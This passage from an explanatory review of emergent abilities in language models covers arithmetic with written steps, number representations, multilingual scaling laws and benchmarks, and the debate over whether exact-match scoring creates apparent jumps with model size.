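A model can also avoid the left-to-right problem by writing out its working before the answer. In the shorter of Lee and colleagues' two formats, the working for 348 + 656 would list "digit 4, carry 1", "digit 0, carry 1" and "digit 0, carry 1", followed by 1004. The model can then write the answer in the normal order because it has already computed every digit. Their 10.6-million-parameter model added perfectly after training on 2,000 examples of this kind, or 1,000 with more detailed working. With reversed answers alone, it needed more than twice as many examples as with the shorter working.

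The intermediate steps have to be easy for the model. In subtraction, one version had the model first decide which number was larger and swap the two if necessary. It did considerably worse than a version that subtracted column by column and corrected the result at the end, mostly because the model misjudged which number was larger. When learning addition, the model eventually reached full accuracy even with random digits or carries in the intermediate steps, though it needed more examples, so it had learned to add without relying on those steps.

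*Shattered Compositionality* (2026) measured how much training time written steps save. A small transformer took about 60,000 training iterations to learn addition in the usual format, 10,000 when it first split each number into hundreds, tens and units, and 1,000 when it also combined the partial results in a separate step. Even with the written steps, the model did not learn the units first, which is the order the pencil-and-paper method would suggest.

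This makes it less surprising that a scratchpad helped LaMDA with eight-digit addition from 40 million parameters up, while GPT-3 without one needed 13 billion to get 8% of three-digit additions right. Those LaMDA models had received further training on written steps. Wei and colleagues report that showing LaMDA such steps only in the input helped with mathematical word problems at 68 billion parameters but not at smaller sizes. Word problems are a different task, but the gap suggests that models can learn to use written steps through training at much smaller sizes than they can from a few examples.

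### How trained models add

*Understanding Addition in Transformers* looks inside a trained one-layer transformer to see how it adds, and finds that it works on each digit position separately and in parallel. The model adds two five-digit numbers in six steps, one for each digit of the answer, and uses different methods for the first, middle and last digits.

General-purpose models seem to split up arithmetic in a similar way. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate pathways for digit positions in several base models, including some that represent a three-digit number as a single token. These models had no special training in arithmetic, but three with fewer than ten billion parameters were highly accurate on simple addition. Llama 3 8B scored 100%, OLMo 2 7B 99% and Gemma 2 9B 98.5%.

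Such models appear to represent numbers internally as waves. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) summarize work on several model families in which a number's position on a slow wave indicates its approximate size, and its positions on faster waves indicate remainders after division, such as whether it is odd or even. Other researchers describe the same pattern as a helix and have found that models add two numbers by combining their helices.

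One model's mistakes fit this picture. Bolton and colleagues found that when Qwen3.5-2B, a two-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, got the tens digit of a product wrong, the digit was still odd or even as it should be 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% for random errors. Its wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average. The model seemed to have the answer's rough size and the digit's parity, but not always the exact digit. Llama and Gemma models of similar size did not show this effect, so it may be peculiar to the Qwen family.

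There is also evidence that models don't learn one general method. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) studied how Gemma 2 2B adds numbers of different lengths and found no single set of rules that it used for all of them. That would help explain why a model that succeeds with three-digit numbers may still fail with four-digit ones.

### Arithmetic in small models now

Bolton and colleagues gave five small models 16,991 multiplication problems, ranging from one-digit by one-digit to three-digit by four-digit. The models could not use a calculator or write out steps.

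| Model | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.4 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 28.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0 |

Qwen3.5-2B correctly solved 66.6% of the problems with one- and two-digit numbers. The largest GPT-3 model, with nearly 90 times as many parameters, got 29.2% on a similar range of numbers, even with fifty solved examples to learn from. The ranking of the five models didn't follow their size either, as the smallest came first and Llama-3.2-3B came last. Similarly, *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) reports that Llama 2 13B represented numbers no better than Llama 2 7B, while Mistral 7B, from another developer, did better than both.

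Multiplication accuracy still falls as the numbers get longer. Qwen3.5-2B fell to 26.5% on three-digit by three-digit problems, and Gemma-4-E2B fell from 40% on two-digit by two-digit problems to 0.8% on three-digit by four-digit problems. Multiplication is harder than addition because the model has to compute several partial products and then add them.

Training aimed at arithmetic also improves accuracy. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) describes a model with fewer than 100 million parameters that solved more than 80% of unseen problems across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It mastered addition and subtraction first, then multiplication, then division.

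### What the arithmetic thresholds measured

GPT-3 began to manage three-digit sums at 13 billion parameters, but a model a thousand times smaller can learn addition almost perfectly, so the task itself doesn't require that many. Size still made a difference within the GPT-3 family. All eight models were trained on the same amount of text and answered without written steps, so neither condition can explain why the largest did so much better than the next largest.

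Addition probably took so large a model because GPT-3 had to learn it from general web text, with numbers split irregularly into tokens, and then answer without intermediate steps. *Language Model Behavior* notes that accuracy on arithmetic problems closely follows how often the numbers occur in training text, which suggests that GPT-3 had too few useful examples of problems with less common numbers. Lee and colleagues show that more examples or a better format can produce the same kind of jump in a model of fixed size. The thresholds most plausibly measured how large a model had to be to learn and perform addition under these conditions. It is unclear how much each condition contributed, and finding out would mean retraining models of GPT-3's size with one condition changed at a time.

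Capacity may still limit how well a model can do long sums and products when it has to answer without writing out the steps. Wei and colleagues suggest that a task may require roughly as many layers as it has sequential steps, and larger models usually have more layers. Writing out the steps relaxes this limit, because the model runs through all its layers again for every token it writes.

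## How does multilingual ability change with model size?

GPT-3's arithmetic thresholds depended on how numbers appeared in its training text. The role of data is easier to check directly for other languages, because developers sometimes publish how much text in each language a model was trained on. In the earliest claim, Wei and colleagues report that answering a set of Persian multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench required both PaLM's training text and 62 billion parameters. On this account, the eight-billion-parameter PaLM was trained on the right text but was too small, while GPT-3 was large enough, with nearly three times as many parameters as the 62-billion-parameter PaLM, but was trained on the wrong text.

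There is little evidence for this. PaLM has no version between 8 and 62 billion parameters, and it differed from GPT-3 in more than its training text. Another passage in the same paper places the improvement on Persian at around the same scale as the improvement on arithmetic in GPT-3 and LaMDA. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the improvement on Persian depended on PaLM's training text.

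*ParsiNLU* (2020), which introduced a set of Persian tests, reports that mT5-XL, a multilingual Google model with about 3.7 billion parameters, came close to human performance on some tasks but did poorly on multiple-choice questions. On a Persian version of Word in Context, where guessing earns 50%, a small model did about as well as a much larger one. *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (Shi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2022) reports that the 540-billion-parameter PaLM got 75.0% after seeing four solved examples. XLM-R Large, a multilingual model about a thousandth of that size, got 75.3% after further training on 5,400 English examples.

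### Translation with and without examples

GPT-3's translation scores are more detailed because Brown and colleagues published them for all eight model sizes. The score, BLEU, measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. The table compares prompts that only describe the task with prompts that also contain 64 translated sentences.

| Parameters | French to English, no examples | French to English, 64 examples | English to Romanian, no examples | English to Romanian, 64 examples |
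|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 1.8 | 5.0 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 350M | 2.5 | 25.5 | 2.7 | 5.9 |
| 760M | 3.5 | 28.5 | 2.5 | 9.3 |
| 1.3B | 3.1 | 31.1 | 2.5 | 10.7 |
| 2.7B | 20.6 | 33.7 | 3.5 | 14.3 |
| 6.7B | 15.1 | 34.9 | 4.2 | 16.3 |
| 13B | 21.8 | 36.6 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
| 175B | 21.2 | 39.2 | 14.1 | 21.0 |

With examples, scores for both French to English and English to Romanian are already rising at 350 million parameters. Without examples, the threshold appears to be 2.7 billion for French to English and 175 billion for English to Romanian. The 1.3-billion model scored 3.1 on French without examples and 31.1 with them, so it could translate French, but the description alone apparently wasn't enough to make it do so. Brown and colleagues describe a smooth improvement with size in every setting, which fits the scores with examples much better than those without.

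GPT-3 was also much better at translating into English than out of it. Given examples, the largest model scored 39.5 from Romanian to English and 21.0 in the other direction. About 93% of the words in its training text were English. Brown and colleagues suspect that its Romanian also suffered because they reused a tokenizer that OpenAI had developed for almost entirely English text.

Transliteration from the International Phonetic Alphabet shows a sharper rise. The model has to turn symbols for speech sounds into ordinary spelling, so the task tests its handling of an unusual script more than its knowledge of a foreign language. According to Wei and colleagues, LaMDA models with up to 27 billion parameters scored close to zero, but their loss on the correct answers fell as they grew, so they were improving before the score rose.

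### Grade-school maths in eleven languages

The best-known multilingual threshold comes from MGSM, a test of written reasoning that Shi and colleagues built from 250 English word problems, each taking two to eight steps to solve. Professional translators put the problems into ten other languages. In the main test, the prompt gave the model six solved examples with the working written out in the language of the question, and the model then wrote its own working and answer. The table gives PaLM's scores at three sizes and each language's share of PaLM's training text.

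| Language | Share of text (%) | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 78.0 | 6.4 | 30.4 | 62.4 |
| German | 3.5 | 6.8 | 24.0 | 49.2 |
| French | 3.3 | 4.4 | 24.0 | 46.4 |
| Spanish | 2.1 | 2.4 | 26.0 | 56.8 |
| Russian | 0.53 | 2.8 | 22.8 | 48.4 |
| Chinese | 0.40 | 4.0 | 24.8 | 46.8 |
| Japanese | 0.38 | 4.4 | 14.8 | 40.0 |
| Thai | 0.04 | 3.2 | 18.0 | 52.8 |
| Telugu | 0.02 | 3.6 | 11.6 | 45.6 |
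| Bengali | 0.006 | 3.2 | 13.6 | 46.0 |
| Swahili | 0.005 | 2.4 | 9.6 | 35.2 |
| Average | | 4.0 | 20.0 | 48.1 |

Wei and colleagues list 62 billion parameters as the threshold for multilingual written reasoning, but English scores rise in the same way. The eight-billion-parameter model could hardly solve these problems in any language, so its main weakness was multi-step reasoning. All three PaLM models were trained on the same amount of text in each language, so extra text can't explain the improvement either.

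The gap between languages narrowed as the model grew. At 62 billion parameters, the four languages with the least text averaged 13.2%, compared with 22.7% for the six from German to Japanese. At 540 billion, the averages were 44.9% and 47.9%. Swahili made up 0.005% of PaLM's 780 billion training tokens, or about 39 million, yet the largest model solved more than a third of the Swahili problems. Shi and colleagues conclude that large models can transfer some of what they learn from languages with plenty of text to languages with little. The ranking of the languages is less certain, because a score near 50% on 250 problems has a standard error of about three points.

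Results for a later GPT-3 model, text-davinci-002, help to separate reasoning from language ability. It solved 53.6% of the problems in English and 0.4% in Telugu. When Google Translate first turned the Telugu problems into English, the model solved 42.8%. It could evidently do the maths but couldn't read or write Telugu well enough to solve the problems in that language.

Writing out the steps improved scores in every language. The largest PaLM averaged 18.6% when it had to answer immediately, 48.1% when it wrote out the steps in the language of the question, and 51.3% when it wrote them in English. MGSM checks only the final number, so a model can score well without reasoning in the language of the question. *Learn Globally, Speak Locally* (2025) reports that several newer models, including Llama 3 70B, often reason in the wrong language on this test.

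### Script and the amount of text

A tokenizer developed mainly on English splits text in other languages into more tokens, especially if they use a different script. With PaLM's tokenizer, a solved MGSM example took 95 tokens on average in English, 105 in Spanish, 173 in Bengali and 199 in Telugu. A Telugu sentence therefore takes up about twice as much of the model's input as its English equivalent, and a billion tokens of training data contain about half as much text in Telugu as in English.

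This affected the GPT-3 comparison. GPT-3's input could hold only 2,048 tokens, so Shi and colleagues had room for six solved examples in English but only one in Telugu, Thai, Bengali or Russian. The missing examples probably explain just a small part of GPT-3's failure in Telugu, because PaLM's Telugu score fell only from 45.6% to 38.0% when it saw one example instead of six.

The effect of adding text is easier to see in Arabic. In *Arabic Stable LM*, Alyafeai, Pieler and colleagues (2024) started with a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained mostly on European languages. They continued its training on a mixture that included 115 billion tokens of Arabic, then compared it with other models on ArabicMMLU, a test of about 14,000 exam questions. They used the cloze format, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to the text of each answer.

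| Base model | Parameters | ArabicMMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Jais | 590M | 35.7 |
| Jais | 1.3B | 37.5 |
| Jais | 2.7B | 39.0 |
| Jais | 6.7B | 40.7 |
| Jais | 13B | 41.9 |
| Qwen2 | 1.5B | 30.5 |
| Arabic Stable LM | 1.6B | 41.1 |

Jais is a family of models trained for Arabic. Its accuracy rises by about 1.4 points with each doubling of size, with no flat stretch between 590 million and 13 billion parameters. The 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on extra Arabic text almost matched the largest Jais model in the table, which is eight times its size, even though the smaller model's tokenizer needs more tokens per Arabic word.

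The gap to Qwen2 suggests that training on Arabic text matters more than size in this range, but the cloze format may exaggerate the gap. SILMA, a nine-billion-parameter model that had done very well on other Arabic tests, scored only 30.8% here. Further training on instructions raised the 1.6-billion-parameter model's score to 45.5%. Some of those instructions were multiple-choice questions generated by another model, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with exam questions.

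### How languages compete and help one another

A model that learns many languages has to fit them all into the same parameters. If it's too small, each new language makes it slightly worse at the others, an effect that researchers call the curse of multilinguality. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured it as part of a study with 774 training runs and models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. They fitted this formula for the loss in each language:

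L = L∞ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D^β

K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens in each language. L∞ is the loss that scaling cannot remove, and the other letters are constants estimated from the runs. With one language, the formula reduces to the one Hoffmann and colleagues fitted for English.

The second term represents limited capacity. Its exponent φ is 0.11, so quadrupling the number of languages in a model of fixed size multiplies the term by 4^0.11, or about 1.16. The third term represents limited text. Its exponent ψ is −0.04, so quadrupling the languages while keeping the amount of text in each one constant multiplies the term by about 0.95. Adding languages leaves fewer parameters for each one, but some of what the model learns from one language carries over to others.

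Longpre and colleagues calculate that a developer who wants to cover four times as many languages, with no increase in loss for any of the original ones, needs 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as many tokens. For a model with two billion parameters, that would mean:

| | 10 languages | 40 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2 billion | 2.8 billion |
| Training tokens in total | 1 trillion | 2.74 trillion |
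| Training tokens per language | 100 billion | 68.5 billion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.2·10²² | 4.6·10²² |

Each language needs 32% less text than before, because the model learns part of each language from the others. Most of the extra compute goes into training on more text, and the model grows fairly little. So the formula gives no reason to expect a model of a few billion parameters to fail at a language just because it has to learn forty. But the formula describes loss, not test scores, and it assumes that every language gets an equal share of the text, whereas English made up 78% of PaLM's training text.

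For unequal shares, Longpre and colleagues use a second formula, in which the loss depends on an effective amount of text:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D_eff^β

D_eff is the sum of the text in the language itself, the text in a few other languages, and all remaining text. Each of those few languages has its own weight for how much it helps, and the remaining text has a single weight. Repeated text counts for less each time the model reads it, which matters for languages such as Swahili, where a long training run has to repeat the same documents many times.

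To test the formula, they fitted it without the largest models and then predicted those models' losses. The predictions had an R² of 0.89, where 1 would be perfect. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, which counted only text in the language itself, had an R² of −0.99, which is worse than always guessing the average loss. Loss in a given language thus seems to change quite regularly with model size, if one accounts for what the model learned from other languages.

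How much two languages help each other depends heavily on whether they share a script. Longpre and colleagues trained two-billion-parameter models on pairs of languages in equal shares, and scored each pair by how many tokens the model needed to match one trained on a single language. A score of zero means the second language neither helped nor hurt. Pairs with the same script averaged −0.23 and pairs with different scripts −0.39. Related languages such as Spanish and Portuguese helped each other, and English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. The help isn't always mutual. For Chinese and Persian, the score differed strongly depending on which was the second language.

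A small model can also benefit from other languages by starting from a multilingual model, as the Arabic one did. At two billion parameters, this beat training from scratch when the developer planned to train on fewer than about 144 billion tokens of the language. Above 283 billion, starting from scratch was better for every language tested. Few languages have that much text, so most small models for a single language should probably start from a multilingual one.

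### Multilingual scores of small models now

Models of about eight billion parameters can now solve many of the problems that PaLM could not solve at that size. *Best-of-L* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B solved 80.4% of the MGSM problems in English and averaged 64.0% across languages. Aya-Expanse 8B, a model developed for multilingual use, did almost as well. On the same set of languages, PaLM 8B had averaged about 4% and PaLM 540B about 50%. *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) lists 78.4% for Gemma 2 9B and 89.3% for OpenAI's much stronger o3-mini, and describes the test as nearly saturated.

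However, the averages in *Best-of-L* leave out Swahili, Telugu and Bengali, three of the four languages with the least text in PaLM's training data, because multilingual models do poorly in them. The same eight-billion-parameter models solve most of the problems in English, so a general inability to reason at that size can't explain their weakness in these languages. A shortage of training text, made worse by tokenization, is the more likely cause. A larger model can make up for some of this, as PaLM did between 62 and 540 billion parameters. Any remaining threshold is therefore better described as a combination of model size and training text than as a number of parameters.

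Models from 2026 do well on broader tests too. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, reports the following scores for two of its small models and for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which has about 120 billion parameters but uses only about five billion for each token.

| Test | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMLU (translated MMLU) | 76.1 | 81.2 | 78.2 |
| MMLU-ProX (harder questions, 29 languages) | 71.5 | 76.3 | 74.5 |
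| INCLUDE (questions from local exams) | 71.0 | 75.6 | 74.0 |
| Global PIQA (everyday physical common sense) | 78.9 | 83.2 | 84.1 |
| PolyMATH (mathematics) | 51.1 | 57.3 | 54.0 |

On translated MMLU, the four-billion-parameter model is more than 50 points above chance. The nine-billion model does better on all five tests, so size still helps. The four-billion model's multilingual average on MMLU-ProX is 7.6 points below its score on the English original, and the nine-billion model's is 6.2 points below. Qwen lists support for 201 languages and dialects but publishes only averages for these tests, which could hide much lower scores in languages with little text.

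Translation errors can also make a model look worse than it is. In *Script Fragmentation and Format* (2025), GPT-4o mini translated 20 English tests into Bengali for about $200. Automated checks confirmed that each item was complete and its answer key intact, but a question can pass such checks and still have lost its meaning. Mistranslated questions lower the highest score any model can reach, whatever its size.

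Even a careful translation keeps the cultural setting of the original. The German examples for MGSM still price bagels in US dollars. Translated versions of MMLU still include material from American licensing exams, which favours models that learned mostly from English text.

Tests written for one country can be much harder. *FarsEval-PKBETS* (2025) introduced 4,000 questions designed around the Persian language and Iran, on subjects such as medicine, law and religion. Three models, including the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, on average gave fully correct answers to fewer than half of them. *PARSE* (Mozafari, Mousavinasab and Jatowt, 2026) found that prompts in Persian raised scores on Persian questions that require reasoning. Further training also raised scores, especially for models already specialized in Persian, so developers can improve a model's Persian without making it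 larger.

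## Can the scoring rule create the jump?

Exact-match scoring gives no credit for a nearly correct answer, so a model could get steadily better at arithmetic for a long time without its score changing. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that many reported jumps came from how researchers scored the models, not from abrupt changes in the models.

### From smooth loss to sudden accuracy

Their argument starts with the loss on each token of the answer. They suppose that it falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, for example as a power law:

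loss = (N / c)^α, with α negative

By the definition of loss, the probability of the correct token is then

p = exp(−loss)

An exact-match score requires all L tokens of the answer to be right. If each one is right with probability p, independently of the others, then

accuracy ≈ p^L

The alternative they propose is token edit distance, which is the number of tokens one would have to change, insert or delete to turn the model's answer into the correct one. When the answer has the right length, this is simply the number of wrong tokens:

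edit distance ≈ L × (1 − p)

For an answer of five tokens, the two scores compare as follows.

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 98% | 90% | 0.1 |

For a five-token answer, raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 70% removes one wrong token on average, and so does raising it from 70% to 90%. But if token errors are independent, the first increase adds 14 points to exact-match accuracy and the second adds 42.

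The formula also explains why longer sums need larger models. Accuracy equals exp(−L × (N / c)^α), so reaching any given accuracy takes more parameters when the answer is longer. If α were −0.5, a five-token answer would need 25 times as many parameters as a one-token answer.

A longer answer does not, however, make the curve steeper on a logarithmic size axis. The steepness depends on α, which sets how fast the loss on the answers falls as models grow. For accuracy to rise from 1% to 90%, that loss must fall by a factor of 44, whatever the length of the answer. With α = −1 this takes 44 times as many parameters, and with α = −0.5 about 1,900 times as many. The exponent of −0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found for ordinary text is far too small to produce a jump. So the argument works only if the loss on arithmetic answers falls much faster than the loss on text in general. This does not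 contradict Schaeffer and colleagues, who use the power law only as an illustration, but smooth scaling laws for text do not by themselves imply a sudden jump in arithmetic accuracy.

### Are the errors independent?

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that token errors are not independent, and defend the formula as an approximation that resembles the published curves. The assumption matters a good deal when errors cluster in the same answers, because the exact-match score is then higher than p^L. Suppose a model gets every token right in half of its five-token answers and every token wrong in the other half. Each token is right 50% of the time, so the formula gives an exact-match score of about 3%, but the actual score is 50%.

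Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested how accuracy falls as a task gets longer. They gave eight repetitive tasks, including arithmetic and reversing a list, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using about 200,000 prompts. The formula with independent errors fitted poorly. In their own account, small inaccuracies in how the model attends to earlier tokens build up over the length of the task, and the model makes a mistake once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which an error can plausibly go. When q is 2, it reduces to

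accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²))

where c is the length of the task. The table compares this formula, with r = 0.001, with independent errors at a rate chosen to match it at length 30.

| Length | Accumulating errors | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 88% |
| 20 | 92% | 77% |
| 30 | 67% | 67% |
| 50 | 33% | 51% |
| 100 | 10% | 26% |

Accuracy stays near 100% for longer and then falls faster. The formula fit most of the tasks well but failed completely on one. Raju and Netrapalli varied task length, not model size, so their results don't show how accuracy rises with scale. They do suggest that p^L is only a rough guide, even though the carrying mistakes that Bie and colleagues studied looked largely independent.

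### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the four GPT-3 models then available through OpenAI's paid interface, which they list at 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers after seeing two solved examples. When the correct answer had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy stayed low in the smaller models and then rose sharply. On the same outputs, token edit distance improved gradually with model size. It also got worse roughly in proportion to the length of the answer, as the formula predicts.

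Schaeffer and colleagues then checked whether the low scores were really zero. On a test of n questions, the smallest score above zero is 1/n, which they call the resolution of the test. A model that gets each digit right 20% of the time will get a five-digit answer right about once in 3,125 attempts. It would probably score zero on a test of 1,000 questions, but on 100,000 it should get about 32 right. They generated more problems and found that all four models scored above chance on both tasks. Each extra digit in the answer reduced accuracy by roughly the same factor.

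A model that scored zero in GPT-3's published results may therefore still have had some ability to add. The 6.7-billion-parameter model solved none of 2,000 five-digit additions, but its true success rate could have been as high as 0.15%, the 95% upper bound. The answers average about 5.5 digits, so under the p^L formula the model could have been getting up to about 30% of the digits right.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of the debate, disputes that the rescored curves are smooth. It points out irregularities in the edit-distance plots for several answer lengths, and notes that Schaeffer and colleagues offer no statistical test of how well their formula matches the data. It also objects to the logarithmic vertical axis in the plots from the larger test sets. On such an axis, a rise from 10% to 100% takes up the same space as one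 from 1% to 10%, so a large practical improvement can look modest. The axis seems reasonable for showing that small models score above zero, but it's a poor way to show that scores don't rise dramatically as models get larger.

A bigger problem is that the rescoring includes no model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, where most of the improvement in GPT-3's arithmetic occurs. Brown and colleagues published results for all eight GPT-3 models, which allow a rough check. The sum of two random numbers below 1,000 has about 3.5 digits on average, so if errors in each digit were independent, the share of correct digits would be the share of correct answers raised to the power 1/3.5.

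| Parameters | Three-digit additions right (%) | Implied share of digits right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 125M | 0.15 | 16 |
| 350M | 0.45 | 21 |
| 760M | 0.30 | 19 |
| 1.3B | 0.55 | 23 |
| 2.7B | 0.75 | 25 |
| 6.7B | 0.90 | 26 |
| 13B | 8.40 | 49 |
| 175B | 80.4 | 94 |

The right-hand column partly supports the mirage argument. For the six smallest models, exact match stays below 1% while the implied digit accuracy climbs from 16% to 26%, so exact match may well have concealed some progress. But digit accuracy still jumps, rising by one point between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters and then by 23 points when the model roughly doubles in size again.

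These figures are approximate, because errors cluster and some sums are much easier than others. GPT-3's tokenizer also often puts several digits into one token, so answers have fewer tokens and the p^L formula accounts for less of the jump.

A second all-or-nothing step may explain some of the remaining jump. If a model always writes its most probable token, a small change in probability can move the correct digit from second place to first, and the written digit then switches from wrong to right at once. Edit distance keeps this step because it is calculated only from what the model wrote. Loss avoids it by using the probability of the correct answer, which might be why the loss on GPT-3's arithmetic answers fell smoothly.

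### Is a nearly correct answer worth anything?

Wei accepts that performance on some tasks improves smoothly under another score but doubts that this matters much. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but Wei thinks giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and wouldn't help test whether the model can add.

Edit distance can also favor the less accurate number, because it counts wrong digits and ignores the size of the error. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724, where the answer 2724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. The answer 9699 is off by only 25, but edit distance ranks it lower because three of its digits are wrong. The score therefore doesn't measure how well a model understands the size of the result.

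Neither objection quite defeats Schaeffer and colleagues' use of edit distance. They use it to find out whether small models are improving, which doesn't require it to match what a user would pay for. They concede that the best score depends on human preferences, and say they know of no research on whether people's judgments of quality have thresholds. Wei says that a smooth substitute score would be very significant if it made the exact-match result predictable, but in 2023 he had seen no substantial evidence that it could.

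In many uses, the requirement to get everything right comes from the task and not from the researcher. Windows on Theory makes this argument about reasoning, where a single wrong step can send the rest of a solution off course. The p^L formula then describes something that really happens to the user. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) turns the formula around to ask how long a task a model can complete. Setting p^L to 50% and solving for L gives these lengths:

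| Accuracy on each step | Steps completed with an even chance of no error |
|---|---|
| 80% | 3 |
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% makes the feasible task ten times as long. The exact lengths are idealized, because the same paper found that real models' accuracy per step is not constant, and models may correct their own mistakes. But a modest gain per step can still greatly change what someone can use the model for.

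Windows on Theory points out that although addition can obviously be scored digit by digit, nobody knows how to split many real tasks into simpler, predictable parts until someone has solved them. A smooth underlying measure may exist for such tasks, but researchers who want an early warning wouldn't yet know how to construct it.

### Which scores show jumps in BIG-Bench?

If scoring rules cause the jumps, the jumps should be concentrated under particular rules. Schaeffer and colleagues checked this in BIG-Bench, using a list of emergent abilities that Wei had annotated by hand. The listed jumps occurred under only 4 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. More than 92% occurred under either exact string match or multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade gives 1 if the correct option is the most probable and 0 otherwise.

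This evidence is suggestive, but its strength depends on how often BIG-Bench uses each metric. If most tasks are scored by exact match or multiple-choice grade, most jumps will appear under those two metrics whatever causes them. Many of the other metrics, such as those for gender bias, also seem made for one or two tasks, so they have few chances to show a jump.

Schaeffer and colleagues also searched for jumps automatically, using the BIG-Bench project's emergence score. The score is the difference between a model family's highest and lowest results, divided by a typical change from one model size to the next (the square root of the median squared change). It is large when most increases in size changed the results little and a few changed them a lot. By this measure, at most 5 of the 39 metrics showed possible emergence.

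Berti and colleagues consider the test too strict. They report that it counted a case as emergent only if its emergence score exceeded 100. In their counterexample, four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The total rise is 85 points and the median change between models is 10, so the emergence score is only 85 / 10 = 8.5, even though most people would call the last step a jump.

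Applying the formula to the GPT-3 results supports their complaint. Three-digit addition gets an emergence score of 321, because the smaller models all score so close to zero that they barely differ. MMLU, with scores of 25.9%, 24.9%, 26.0% and 43.9%, gets only 17, so a cut-off of 100 would exclude the result behind the ten-billion-parameter figure. The emergence score strongly favours tasks where guessing scores zero, because chance variation around 25% is enough to raise the typical change between small models and so lower the score. This does not affect the 92% figure, which comes from the hand-made list.

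Some of the jumps may also be luck. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that these give around a million combinations. Multiplying their figures gives closer to 90,000, but even with that many, a few curves could easily look like jumps by chance.

### Making vision models look emergent

Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose. They chose image tasks because, as far as they knew, nobody had reported abilities appearing abruptly in them.

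Their first example was a set of small networks that compress photographs and reconstruct them. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then scored the networks instead by the share of images whose error was below a fixed cut-off. With a suitable cut-off, this share stayed near zero for the smaller networks and then rose sharply.

In the other two examples, networks classified handwritten digits and characters. Accuracy on single images rose smoothly with size. When the researchers gave credit only if a network classified every image in a group correctly, the smaller networks appeared unable to do the task at all.

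These experiments show that a scoring rule alone can produce an apparent jump, but they are weaker evidence about any particular language benchmark. Schaeffer and colleagues set the handwritten-character curve beside the published MMLU curve, and the two look alike. But the character score required three correct answers in a row, while each MMLU question requires only one letter, so the resemblance doesn't show that the MMLU curve has the same cause. Schaeffer and colleagues caution that they are not claiming language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that some earlier reports of them appear to be mirages.

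### When loss improves and accuracy does not

Wei and colleagues had considered the scoring explanation a year earlier. They compared loss with the usual scores for LaMDA on six BIG-Bench tasks, three with written answers and three multiple-choice. On all six, including phonetic transliteration, loss was already improving in models that still scored close to chance. They concluded that such scores can mask progress, but called this "at best an incomplete explanation" of emergence. Jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require the model to get a long answer entirely right. And the loss curves did not show the model size at which accuracy would start to rise.

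On the written-answer tasks, the loss curves also bent at about the model size where the scores rose. Wei considers the bend in phonetic transliteration large enough to break the earlier trend. He also points to tasks on which performance gets worse over several increases in model size before it suddenly improves, and he doubts that a different scoring rule would make those curves smooth.

Wei and colleagues also tried scores that give partial credit, including BLEU, and found that three written-answer tasks still showed a jump at the same size. Schaeffer and colleagues reply, with good reason, that partial credit does not guarantee a smooth score. BLEU counts matching sequences of one, two, three and four words and multiplies the results together. A perfect three-word answer contains no four-word sequence, so it can score zero. In simulations, BLEU fell sharply when the error rate per token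 rose only slightly. This reply does not address the bends in the loss.

When Schaeffer and colleagues replaced accuracy with the Brier score on multiple-choice tasks, LaMDA's jumps disappeared. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the true answer. Berti and colleagues note that this involved only three tasks, because a fourth task in the comparison had shown no jump under the original score.

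A smooth improvement in loss or in the Brier score is also ambiguous. Wei and colleagues found that the average log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect options on the three classification tasks rose together up to a certain model size. They then separated, and accuracy improved substantially at that point. Wei and colleagues attribute the joint rise to larger models giving fewer extreme probabilities.

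For example, suppose a small model taking a two-option test always gives one option a probability of 99%, and that option is correct half the time. A larger model gives each option 50% on every question. Neither model's probabilities indicate which option is correct.

| | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Average loss on the correct option | 2.31 | 0.69 |
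| Average Brier score | 0.98 | 0.50 |

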